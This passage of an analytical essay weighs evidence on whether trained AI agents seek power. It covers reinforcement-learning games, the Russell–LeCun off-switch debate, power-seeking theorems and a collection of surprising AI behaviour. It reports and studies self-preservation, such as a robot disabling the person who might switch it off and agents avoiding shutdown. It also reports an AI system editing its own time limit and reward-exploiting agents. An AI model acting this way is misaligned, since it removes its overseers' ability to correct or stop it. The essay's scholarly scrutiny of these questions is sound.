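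Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and measured aggressiveness as the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and were less aggressive where apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed the firing rate, it almost always increased it. The paper shows these rates only in charts.

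An example with invented figures shows why scarcity matters. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, and aiming and firing take five steps, during which it picks nothing. A successful attack removes the rival for 25 steps.

- *Scarce apples.* One apple grows every five steps. Two agents sharing the patch get 0.1 apples per step each, while an agent alone gets 0.2. The attack costs half an apple and gains 2.5.
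- *Scarce apples, short removal.* The rival is gone for only three steps. The attack still costs half an apple but gains only 0.3.
- *Plentiful apples.* One apple grows every step. Each agent is already picking as fast as it can, so the attack costs 2.5 apples and gains nothing.

The last case matches what Leibo and colleagues found. When apples were very abundant, even the agents that gave the most weight to future rewards did not learn to attack, because no agent could pick apples as fast as they grew, so removing a rival brought no benefit. This is the closest Gathering comes to a usefulness test, but it is only a partial one, because these agents were trained with plenty of apples from the start and had no habit of attacking to give up.

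Leibo and colleagues also asked what kind of situation the agents were in. They took peaceful policies from the settings with abundant apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from the settings with scarce apples and long removals, and played them against each other. Call the average score $R$ when both players are peaceful, $P$ when both are aggressive, $T$ for an aggressive player facing a peaceful one, and $S$ for that peaceful player. The situation is a social dilemma if

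$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad 2R>T+S,$$

and if at least one of $T>R$ (greed) and $P>S$ (fear) also holds. When both hold, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were of this kind. The greed comes from the chance to take all the apples. The fear comes from the fact that two aggressive players keep removing each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does.

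How often agents attacked also depended on how they were trained. Agents with a higher discount factor $\gamma$, which give later rewards more weight, attacked more. An attack pays off only after a delay, and an apple 20 steps away keeps about 82% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 12% at $\gamma = 0.9$. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less, apparently because this helped them dodge more than it helped them aim.

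Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, a companion game in which two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close when one catches it. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to how hard each behavior is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so in each game the larger network mastered the harder skill. On this evidence, a more capable agent is better at whatever complicated behavior its game rewards, which means the aggression in Gathering does not by itself support the pessimist.

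### The common-pool harvest game

In Gathering, apples always grow back. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made regrowth depend on how many apples the agents leave. If $L$ is the number of apples within two squares of an empty spot, the chance that a new apple appears there at each step is

$$p(L)=\begin{cases}0 & L=0\\ 0.01 & L=1\text{ or }2\\ 0.05 & L=3\text{ or }4\\ 0.1 & L>4\end{cases}$$

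An empty spot regrows its apple in about ten steps on average when many apples surround it, but in about a hundred when only one or two are nearby. Once agents have stripped a patch bare, nothing grows there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The setup resembles Shah and colleagues' tree-harvesting world, except that several agents share the same stock and a reset undoes the damage.

Agents earn a reward for each apple they collect. They can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent in its path for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit transfers no points. The target can't harvest while it is removed, and the agent that fires loses a little time it could have spent collecting apples.

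Because one agent's score says little about a group, Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures. Efficiency is the total reward that the agents collect per step. Sustainability is the average time at which they collect it. Agents who harvest evenly through the whole game score about 500 on this measure, while agents who harvest evenly but exhaust the apples by the halfway point score about 250. Peace is the average number of agents in play rather than in time-out. Equality depends on how far apart the agents' total rewards are. Let $\bar R$ be the average total reward, and let $D$ be the average gap between the rewards of two agents picked at random, where the same agent may come up twice. Then

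$$E=1-\frac{D}{2\bar R}$$

If all agents earn the same, $E$ is 1. If one of twelve agents takes everything, $E$ falls to 1/12, or about 0.08.

Perolat and colleagues first trained an agent alone, on a small map where even random wandering sometimes clears every apple. It learned to harvest sustainably. That makes sense, since a lone agent that leaves an apple gets all the apples that grow because of it, while an agent in a group has to share them. If leaving one apple leads to three more, a lone agent gains three by waiting, but each agent in a group of twelve can expect only a quarter of an apple, so it does better by taking the apple now. Economists call the resulting depletion the tragedy of the commons.

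A group of agents trained on a larger map went through three phases. Perolat and colleagues call the first naivety. For about 900 games, the agents wandered, gradually got better at finding dense patches of apples, and left plenty uncollected. They also quickly learned not to use the beam, because it brought them no reward.

In the next phase, tragedy, the agents had become good at harvesting and stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples per game as at the start, when they moved at random. Each agent learned from its own reward, but their combined learning left every agent with fewer apples. As with the tree harvester, this is depletion rather than acquisitiveness in the stricter sense.

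The recovery began after about 1,500 games, in the phase called maturity, when the agents learned that removing a rival while apples were scarce left more for themselves. They gradually began to fire even when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. With many agents in time-out, fewer were harvesting, so the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the game, and sustainability finished considerably lower.

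According to an analysis of incentives late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam, no matter how many others used it. But the group's average reward was highest when seven agents did not use it. So the agents had an incentive to fight more than was good for the group, although some fighting was better than none.

### Territory

The clearest case of an agent controlling a resource in these games comes from an experiment by Perolat and colleagues. They wanted to know whether an agent would learn to keep others out of part of the map, and they made this easier by letting only one agent in twelve use the beam. That agent learned to stay in a smaller part of the map than the others and drive them off with the beam. It harvested its territory sustainably and collected more apples than the others, which generally exhausted the rest of the map.

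The agent took control of the land and then left enough apples on it for the stock to recover, because it could expect to collect most of what grew there. It resembled the lone agent on the small map, except that it had to keep others out. This was instrumental acquisition at others' expense, but it also left the agent's patch in better condition than the shared land. The agent had an unusual advantage, a weapon that its eleven rivals lacked, so we can't tell from this run how often territories would form between equals.

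Another experiment comes closer to that question. All twelve agents could use the beam, and the maps differed in how easy it was to keep others out. On a map where each region had a single entrance, rewards became very unequal. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time, although the others eventually caught up. On another map, where one region had denser apples that grew back faster, the others never caught up with the early leader. When Perolat and colleagues added entrances or removed the inner walls, learning first no longer gave any agent a lasting advantage.

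## What an existence proof establishes

An existence proof is a single case which shows that something can happen. In mathematics one case can be decisive: the number 2 refutes the claim that every prime is odd. Pessimists use hide-and-seek in the same way, and their argument runs as follows:

- *No drives at the start.* The agents began with random weights, so they had no inclination to take or hold anything.
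- *No reward for control.* They got no points for holding or locking objects.
- *Control learned.* The hiders came to lock ramps where the seekers couldn't use them.
- *Conclusion.* Optimization alone can produce control-seeking.

### Objections to the premises

If self-play works like a fast form of evolution, the agents, which began without drives, may soon have developed them. Baker and colleagues encourage this comparison by attributing the complexity and diversity of life on Earth to competition between organisms. They hoped to start a similar arms race between their agents.

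The likeness is only partial. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, and the successful ones leave more offspring. Some researchers do train agents roughly like this, keeping many at once and replacing the weaker ones with modified copies of the stronger. Baker and colleagues did not use this method, which is called population-based training. In the runs they report, all the agents shared one set of weights, which the training algorithm adjusted after each batch of play. The algorithm did not copy or discard any agents. If a critic stretches "selection" to cover this too, the term applies to every trained AI system.

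The designers put ramps in the world and gave the agents a way to lock them, though they didn't reward the hiders for doing so. They also changed the world when the agents exploited it in unwanted ways. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about AI systems that surprised their makers, reports that the play area originally had no edge. The hiders grabbed a wall and ran backward with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The designers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Much the same reward for hiding therefore produced hiders that fled with a wall in one world and hiders that locked ramps in another.

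A pessimist can fairly reply that the real world is already full of things worth controlling, such as money, computers and passwords. But then the pessimist can't attribute acquisitive behavior to optimization alone. Optimization produced ramp-locking in a world where locking ramps increased reward. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about a boat-racing game, in which an agent circled a lagoon to hit targets that kept reappearing. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race. They think it would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places.

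Baker and colleagues measured how far the ramps and boxes moved and how many were locked, not control itself, so a skeptic may also suspect that "control" is the observer's interpretation. For the ramps, though, the rules of the game give the word a plain meaning: the team that locks a ramp decides whether it moves, and the other team can't change that.

A hider that locks a ramp controls the ramp, but it takes further argument to get from there to an advanced AI's control over people. This is easy to forget when the same word is used for both. Thorstad complains that few people who make the argument about power-seeking AI discuss at any length what they mean by power. He cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

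The remaining, narrower conclusion is that in a world where control helps an agent score, training can produce one that takes control of objects at a rival's expense, with no evolved drive and no reward for control. This is enough to establish the No Evolved Drive claim, and it is more than LeCun and Zador allowed for in their article.

### Coffee and the off switch

Stuart Russell thought the same point could be made without training anything. He argued this in the comments after LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook in 2019, in an exchange a reader later preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a "toy MDP", or Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a world with states, actions and rewards. In it, an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the agent off,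 and the agent has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that the agent will press the button as part of the optimal solution, however small the chance that the person acts, and that it needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do so.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person switches the agent off with probability 0.05. An agent that leaves the person alone can expect 0.95, while one that presses the button is certain to get the coffee and can expect 1. The best policy is therefore to press the button, for a gain of 0.05.

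LeCun's main answer was that designers would add terms to the objective. If they subtract a penalty $c$ for pressing the button, pressing is worth $1-c$, and

$$1-c<0.95\quad\text{whenever}\quad c>0.05$$

Any penalty above 0.05 reverses the choice. LeCun thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave such penalties out of a superintelligent machine. He compared Russell's argument to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and wrote that the warning is true but that we would not leave out the brakes.

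LeCun also replied that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is correct in the toy world, where the button is worth nothing when there is no more coffee to fetch, and it shows that the behavior is instrumental. But by then the robot has already disabled the person. LeCun also held that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than the goals designers build in. This is true in the toy world too, where disabling the person is worth a twentieth as much as the coffee, but that is still enough for the robot to do it if nothing in the reward function counts against it.

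Zador questioned whether pressing the button is optimal. Unless the robot is omnipotent, he argued, attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If there is a 10% chance that somebody stops the robot after it presses the button, pressing is worth only 0.90, and the robot does better not to press it. A delay can have the same effect. If pressing takes one step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the robot loses 10% of the coffee's value to protect itself against a loss of 5%. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it loses only 1%, so pressing is worthwhile again. Russell's "however small" therefore holds only if using the button has no downside for the robot.

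Russell answered that he had been talking about the problem as he defined it. He said that objecting that a different problem has a different solution is like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would change if one of the 2s were a 3. Zador pointed out that someone asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could answer 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely solution. Russell was defending a claim about what can follow from a harmless goal, while Zador was disputing how often it would.

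LeCun's penalty is harder to get right than the coffee example suggests. If a task is worth $V$ and the chance of interruption is $p$, the penalty has to exceed $pV$. For a task worth 1,000 with the same 5% chance of interruption, the threshold is 50, so a penalty of 1, which is ample for coffee, makes no difference. The penalty also has to cover the right actions. A robot that loses points for pressing the button could still lock the person out of the room. Zador pointed out that an omnipotent robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also something we want to avoid. Another participant, Richard Mallah, thought there were too many caveats to write each one into an objective.

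LeCun answered that designers need not think of everything in advance, because they can add terms to the objective when bad behavior appears. He expected this to be easier with machines than with people, since engineers can modify a machine's firmware directly. In the toy world, however, an update that removed coffee from the objective would deprive the agent of its reward, just as the off switch would. If the agent could block the engineer as easily as it can switch off the person, the best policy under the old objective would be to block the engineer. LeCun's remedy works if engineers keep access that the agent can't take away, and he gave reasons to expect that they would. He argued that machines remain vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power. Russell called the idea of a second machine terrifying.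 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who summarized the debate, took him to mean that such machines would be armed and could have faulty objectives of their own.

Russell and LeCun also drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because capable people had given an enormously influential system the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because the company noticed the side effects and corrected them. Both descriptions are accurate, but it is still disputed whether the correction would come in time if the system were much more powerful. LeCun suggested that he and Russell disagreed about this. Bengio wondered if part of the difference was in how much risk each side would tolerate, since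 LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell would not.

Russell refuted the claim that a machine needs a built-in instinct before it will protect itself. LeCun showed that the conclusion depends on what the designers leave out. Neither showed how often designers will leave out something that matters, and a toy world can't show this either, because its author decides what goes into it.

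Russell's robot is also hypothetical. His calculation gives the best policy, but an agent that learns by trial and error may never find it, for instance because it never tries the button. The trained hiders did discover that locking ramps was worthwhile, although they never did in runs with small batches of experience. Together, the two examples establish that control can be useful when nobody rewards it, and that agents can learn this through training.

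### From one case to a rate

One clear exception refutes the claim that only evolved creatures seek control, because that claim is universal. The same exception is just one data point for the claim that AI systems usually seek control, which is about frequency.

Even within hide-and-seek, three training runs leave it uncertain how often ramp defense emerges. If only 37% of runs led to it, three out of three would still do so about one time in twenty ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). More runs would narrow the estimate, but only for hide-and-seek, because they would all share one scoring rule and one designer's choice of objects.

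Collections of cases are a natural place to look for the frequency that an existence proof does not provide. The most substantial recent one, published by Dharna and colleagues in August 2026, has 26 stories representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the others come from interviews, blog posts and publications. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model will misbehave, so nearly all the surprises turned up while people were trying to do something else. This makes them more convincing than behavior that someone set out to provoke.

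A few of the stories describe behavior close to acquisitiveness. A program controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This put so much strain on the machine that the physicists asked the researchers not to do it again. The AI Scientist, a language-model system that runs its own machine-learning experiments, hit its two-hour time limit and edited its code to allow four hours.

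But the main text doesn't count the projects in which nothing surprising happened. The rate would be 26% if the 26 stories came from 100 projects, and 0.026% if they came from 100,000. The rate is also unknown for the AI Scientist. Its developers report that it wrote hundreds of papers in a week and "occasionally" tried to run its code for longer, and they describe two such runs.

Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behavior "commonplace" in modern AI and write that creativity and even mischief are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents, without giving the total number of cases. They base the second remark on a simulated humanoid that learned to slide along on its hips, barely using its feet, and an earlier six-legged robot that flipped over to move without its feet touching the ground. Two different search methods found these similar tricks, which is good evidence that the trick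 doesn't depend on one method, but the examples don't show how many robots walked normally.

The true rate could be higher or lower than the published stories suggest. People are more likely to tell colleagues about a boat that goes in circles and catches fire than about one that finishes the race. But researchers often fix an exploit and move on without writing it up, and 16 of these stories might also have gone unwritten. Dharna and colleagues also report that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. This evidence is informal, but it bears on the rate because those developers have seen their own uneventful projects as well as their surprising ones. However, it concerns loopholes in general, and most of the loopholes in the collection have nothing to do with gaining control.

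One of them led agents to give up control. Researchers were training teams of agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and the rewards were rising. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over the units and fought well. This is also an existence proof, since it shows that optimization can produce agents that give up control, just as the ramps show that it can produce agents that seek it. The two results are compatible with almost any view about which outcome is more common.

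### How much the toy result should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over another. What matters is how probable each hypothesis made the result. Take two hypotheses about trained agents:

- *Acquisitive by default.* They tend to gather resources and control in most settings, whether or not the task rewards it.
- *Acquisitive only where the task rewards it.* They do so when it raises their score, and otherwise don't bother.

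Locking ramps raised the hiders' score, so both hypotheses predict it. Say that the first gives the toy result a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.85, and that a reader starts with a probability of 0.30 for "by default" and 0.70 for the alternative. (These numbers, like all the others in this example, are illustrative.) Then

$$P(\text{by default}\mid\text{result})=\frac{0.30\times0.95}{0.30\times0.95+0.70\times0.85}=\frac{0.285}{0.880}\approx0.32$$

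The toy result has raised the probability from 0.30 to about 0.32. It is evidence for the pessimist, but very little.

We can add a third hypothesis, that only evolved creatures seek control, and assume the result would have a probability of 0.02 if it were true. The reader starts by giving this hypothesis a probability of 0.40 and divides the remaining 0.60 between the other two in the same proportions as before.

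| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability it gave the result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only evolved creatures seek control | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Acquisitive only where the task rewards it | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Acquisitive by default | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The claim about evolved creatures is nearly eliminated. The probability of "by default" rises from 0.18 to 0.32, which may explain why the toy cases impress people who had always assumed that machines lack such urges. But almost all of this gain comes from the drop in the probability of the claim about evolved creatures. The skeptic's hypothesis gains even more, and the probabilities of the two remaining hypotheses hardly change relative to each other.

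A pessimist might object that 0.85 is hindsight, and that before anyone had seen the hiders lock a ramp, a skeptic would have been less sure that they would learn to. If the right figure was 0.50, a reader who started at 0.30 should end at about 0.45, which is a real change. The objection is reasonable in general, since results often seem obvious afterward, but in this case there is some evidence against it. Baker and colleagues express surprise that the seekers later got around the ramp defense by box surfing, and they seem to have been less surprised by the ramp defense itself.

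Several toy results can provide stronger evidence than one. If ten independent results each had probability 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.85 under the other, together they would raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.30 to about 0.57. But the results would have to be a fair sample. Someone who searches thousands of projects and keeps only the striking cases could fill a book whichever hypothesis is true, so the book would barely favor either one. Without knowing how many projects were searched, readers can't tell whether ten results are a fair sample or the ten most striking out of ten thousand.

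This calculation doesn't affect the argument of a pessimist who agrees with Omohundro. His chess robot seeks money because money helps it win, so it fits the hypothesis that agents are acquisitive only where the task rewards it. The pessimist can accept that hypothesis in full and add that nearly every task worth giving to an advanced system rewards gaining resources or control. The disagreement is then about how many tasks reward acquisition, as hide-and-seek does, and how many are like noughts and crosses, where a perfect player has no use for anything more. Running more games of hide-and-seek can't show how common each kind of task is, however the hiders behave.

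## Whether mathematical results extend the toy cases to agents in general

Nobody can train agents under every possible reward function to find out how often control is worth having, but a theorem might answer the question. If gaining control were the best policy under most reward functions, the hiders' locked ramp would be one instance of a general pattern, and it would matter much less that the evidence comes from three runs of one game. Turner and colleagues made the best-known attempt at such a theorem, and most later attempts build on it.

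### A number for power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away. To measure the power of a state, they imagine an agent that starts there and acts optimally, first for one reward function and then for another, and they average how well it does. They call the result POWER:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

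Here $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy for reward function $R$, and $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step. For example, an agent that gets reward $r$ at every future step has a discounted total of $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, which the factor converts back to $r$.

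Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors and can't come back once it leaves. The left door leads to a closet with a single square, where the agent stays forever. The right door leads to a room with two squares, and the agent can stay on either or move between them. Each square's reward is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

In the closet, the agent gets whatever its one square pays, which averages 1/2, so the closet has POWER 1/2. In the room, it can settle on the better of two squares. The chance that both rewards fall below $x$ is $x^2$, so the better one averages

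$$\int_0^1 (1-x^2)\,dx=\frac{2}{3}$$

and the room has POWER 2/3.

An agent that cares enough about the future should take whichever door leads to the best of the three squares. Each square is equally likely to be the best, and two of them are in the room, so the door to the room is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions. An agent that cares only about its next step compares the closet with the first square inside the room, so each door is optimal for half of the reward functions.

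The imbalance grows with the number of options. If the closet stands for being shut down and there are 99 other places to end up, shutdown is the best outcome for only one reward function in a hundred. Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* applies this kind of count to noughts and crosses, with random rewards for the final positions instead of a reward for winning. In one position, a move that leaves five endings open is optimal for half of the reward functions, while each move that ends the game immediately is optimal for a tenth.

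### Counting shuffled rewards

These fractions depend on the distribution of reward functions. If it included only functions that rewarded being in the closet, the closet would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by taking any reward function and shuffling its values among the states.

A reward function might, for example, give 0.9 to the closet and 0.5 and 0.1 to the two squares in the room. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three squares. The closet gets 0.9 in two of them, so a far-sighted agent prefers the left door in those two and the right door in the other four. The count is the same for any three different numbers.

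The general theorem compares what an agent can do from two states. If the possibilities at the first state include a copy of those at the second, after relabeling some states, then the first state has more POWER under at least as many shuffles as the second. A companion theorem covers actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If one part contains a copy of the other, entering the larger part is optimal at least as often as entering the smaller one. Many worlds in which an agent can be destroyed or switched off have this structure, because an agent that has been destroyed or switched off has only one option.

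The theorems support a weaker claim than the phrase "power-seeking" suggests. An agent that stayed in the hall forever would keep every option open, but it would get only the hall's reward, so for most reward functions it should leave. Turner's post compares this to consumers, who earn money to spend it. At most, then, the theorems describe instrumental acquisition, and they give no reason to expect an agent to collect keys it can't use.

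The results also concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Even within the theory, the option with more POWER isn't always the one that more reward functions favor. The same post constructs a small world with a lopsided distribution of rewards, in which about 91% of reward functions favor the state that leaves the agent no further choices.

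### From optimal agents to trained ones

These results apply to agents that act optimally, which trained agents seldom do. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended them to a wide range of decision procedures that he calls retargetable. A procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as which state has the high reward, can redirect its choice from one option to another. Useful training methods are often retargetable, since a method that produced the same behavior whatever the reward would be useless. Turner also showed that as the power at stake grows, a larger share of the possible settings lead to power-seeking.

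Training might still pick out the harmless settings. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses this by considering only the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

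They then put the agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training gave it no experience of the states it can reach from there, so shuffling the rewards of those states doesn't change how it should have behaved in training. Every shuffled version of a compatible goal is therefore also compatible.

Suppose one of these goals gives 8 points for shutting down, which the agent can do only once, and 0.5 points per step for standing on a certain square. With $\gamma = 0.9$, standing there forever is worth as much as ten immediate steps, or 5 points, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes standing on the square worth 80 points and shutting down worth 0.5, so the agent doesn't shut down. If the agent can reach $n$ squares of this kind, every goal that leads it to shut down has $n$ swapped versions that don't, and no two goals share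 a swapped version. So at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when there are nine such squares.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like to see others relax:

- the agent learns a goal during training
- training picks that goal at random from the compatible set
- there are finitely many states and actions
- no reward is negative
- the agent gives enough weight to the future
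- the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training

The assumption that an agent's goal is picked at random from those compatible with its training matters most for the toy cases. "Collect keys" and "open chests" were both compatible with the key collector's training, but the first may have been easier to learn. If training favors goals that are easy to learn, an agent's probability of having a goal that leads it to avoid shutdown could be higher or lower than the share of compatible goals that do so.

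The assumption of free shuffling is also doubtful for a neural network, which tends to treat similar situations similarly, so what it learned about old states limits what it is likely to value in new ones. The theorem still shows that good behavior in training does not guarantee good behavior afterward, and that the goals compatible with training need not be evenly balanced between shutting down and carrying on. It does not establish how often trained agents avoid shutdown, which still has to be measured.

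### Two agents in a maze

The toy cases that worry people most involve rivals, whereas the theorems concern a single agent. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to a pair of agents in a maze of 31 squares. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI. They computed POWER for the pair as follows:

1. They drew a reward function for each agent, with no connection between the two.
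2. They trained Agent H to its best policy while Agent A moved at random.
3. They froze that policy and trained Agent A to its best policy against it.
4. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions and averaged how well each agent could do from every combination of positions.

The freezing represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem to stand still. It also gives Agent A a large advantage, since Agent H never gets to respond.

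They then checked whether positions that were good for one agent were also good for the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents' POWER rose and fell together, and a negative correlation would mean that one agent tended to have more POWER where the other had less.

| Agents | Correlation when they can share a square | Correlation when they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
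| Far-sighted ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals were unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". When the agents could no longer share a square, conflict eased between short-sighted agents but grew between far-sighted ones. The short-sighted agents both had fewer options when they stood next to each other, so both did better apart. A far-sighted Agent A had its highest POWER when it was close enough to trap Agent H in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9, which surprised the researchers.

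The corridor result resembles the hiders and their ramps, but the researchers report how valuable the blocking position was on average, not how often Agent A went there or trapped anyone. They trained each policy on an ordinary random reward function and calculated the POWER values afterward. They never trained an agent to seek POWER or to act on those values. So the experiment supports a claim about what would be useful to agents with many different goals, but provides little evidence about what trained agents do.

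Part of the conflict also comes from how the researchers set up the rewards. Each agent's reward depended on where both agents stood, so whenever Agent A took a step, Agent H faced completely different rewards. If each agent had cared only about its own square, and the two could pass through each other, neither agent's position would have affected the other's POWER and the correlation would have been exactly zero. People do care what an AI does with the world, but the conflict then comes from the people and the AI caring about the same things, not from a need for power that every goal shares.

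Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and they reported only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They also found that the conflict disappeared when the two agents had identical goals.

### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that counting arguments like these depend on how we draw the map. Suppose we enlarge the closet into a region he calls Dreamland, with 98 squares, each one step from every other. The agent still can't leave, and it can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. The best of the hundred squares now lies in the closet 98 times out of 100, so the reasoning that favored the room now favors the closet.

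Thorstad thinks this example presents Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, but then the danger has an easy fix, since we could give every AI a Dreamland and tell it how to get there. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the squares in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it gives up the counting argument. If 98 similar squares count as roughly one, then we can't predict what agents will prefer by counting the states on a map, and this applies equally to the original case, where shutdown was a single state.

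The easy fix would probably fail in practice. Russell's coffee robot has no reason to visit Dreamland, because there is no coffee there, and developers train useful systems on rewards found in the outside world. But this argument depends on the goals people give machines and does not follow from the number of states, so a pessimist who uses it is no longer relying on the theorem.

The pessimist can give a better reply by taking the second option and counting only differences that goals are likely to be about. The world outside contains coffee, money, people and proofs, and an agent could plausibly care about any of these, while few goals distinguish one sheep from the next. Counted this way, being switched off is still one possibility among a great many. This reply seems right, but it requires a judgment about which goals are plausible, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed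 to work without one.

### Shuffled values and actual agents

Thorstad's second objection is more damaging. The agent that values the closet at 0.9 and the two squares in the room at 0.5 and 0.1 goes left. Four of the six shuffled versions of its values would send it right, but the agent acts only on the values it has.

The count could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of those other versions. Thorstad doubts this for an intelligent agent with reasonable training. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her, and valuing these outcomes at 1 and −100. He argues that it is implausible that he could easily have had these values swapped. He also argues that adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal, although it greatly increases the number of shuffles that favor crime.

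Training is supposed to make some values much more likely than others, so the shuffles are not equally probable. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly answers this objection by counting only goals that fit the training, but it treats those goals as equally likely, which Thorstad would dispute for the same reason. The disagreement is about how firmly training fixes an agent's values in situations it never covered. The shield collectors and key collectors suggest that training can fix them rather loosely, though these agents' goals were far from random.

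Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* points to a related weakness. On Thorstad's account, Gallow agrees that very capable agents may favor keeping their options open, but doubts that this gives them a reason to disempower people, since doing so could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Wanting to keep an option is also different from wanting to make it as secure as possible. For example, someone can like being able to walk home through the park without trying to buy it. Gallow concludes that we can't show that agents will seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about what they want.

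Turner himself has made one of the strongest statements against relying on this work. In his 2022 thesis, he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In May 2023, he added a note at the top of his post on power-seeking, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and referred readers to his post *Reward is not the optimization target*.

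The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In training, however, the reward only determines which actions the algorithm makes more likely, and the agent may learn to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did. If agents don't generally adopt their reward functions as goals, we can't infer how many agents will seek power from how many reward functions favor it.

The note gives skeptics only limited support, because Turner did not withdraw the mathematics and wrote that the later work on retargetable procedures treated reward functions more realistically. He also did not say whether he still thinks advanced AI is likely to seek power. But pessimists can't claim the lead author's support if they cite the original theorem as a prediction about trained agents.

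### Near-absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to keep what is right in the idea. He replaces the reward functions of reinforcement learning with decision trees, in which the agent chooses some branches, chance determines others, and every path ends in an outcome. The agent assigns a number to each outcome and maximizes the expected value. Tarsney assumes we know only that these numbers aren't all equal.

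In this setting, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes. If one branch offers everything another does and something extra, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the branch with more. If that branch widens the agent's choices in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

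Gallow had warned that on some definitions of power, "power is useful" is a tautology. Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary, but points out that they also imply that an agent certain to prefer the more powerful position will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it, if the risk is small enough.

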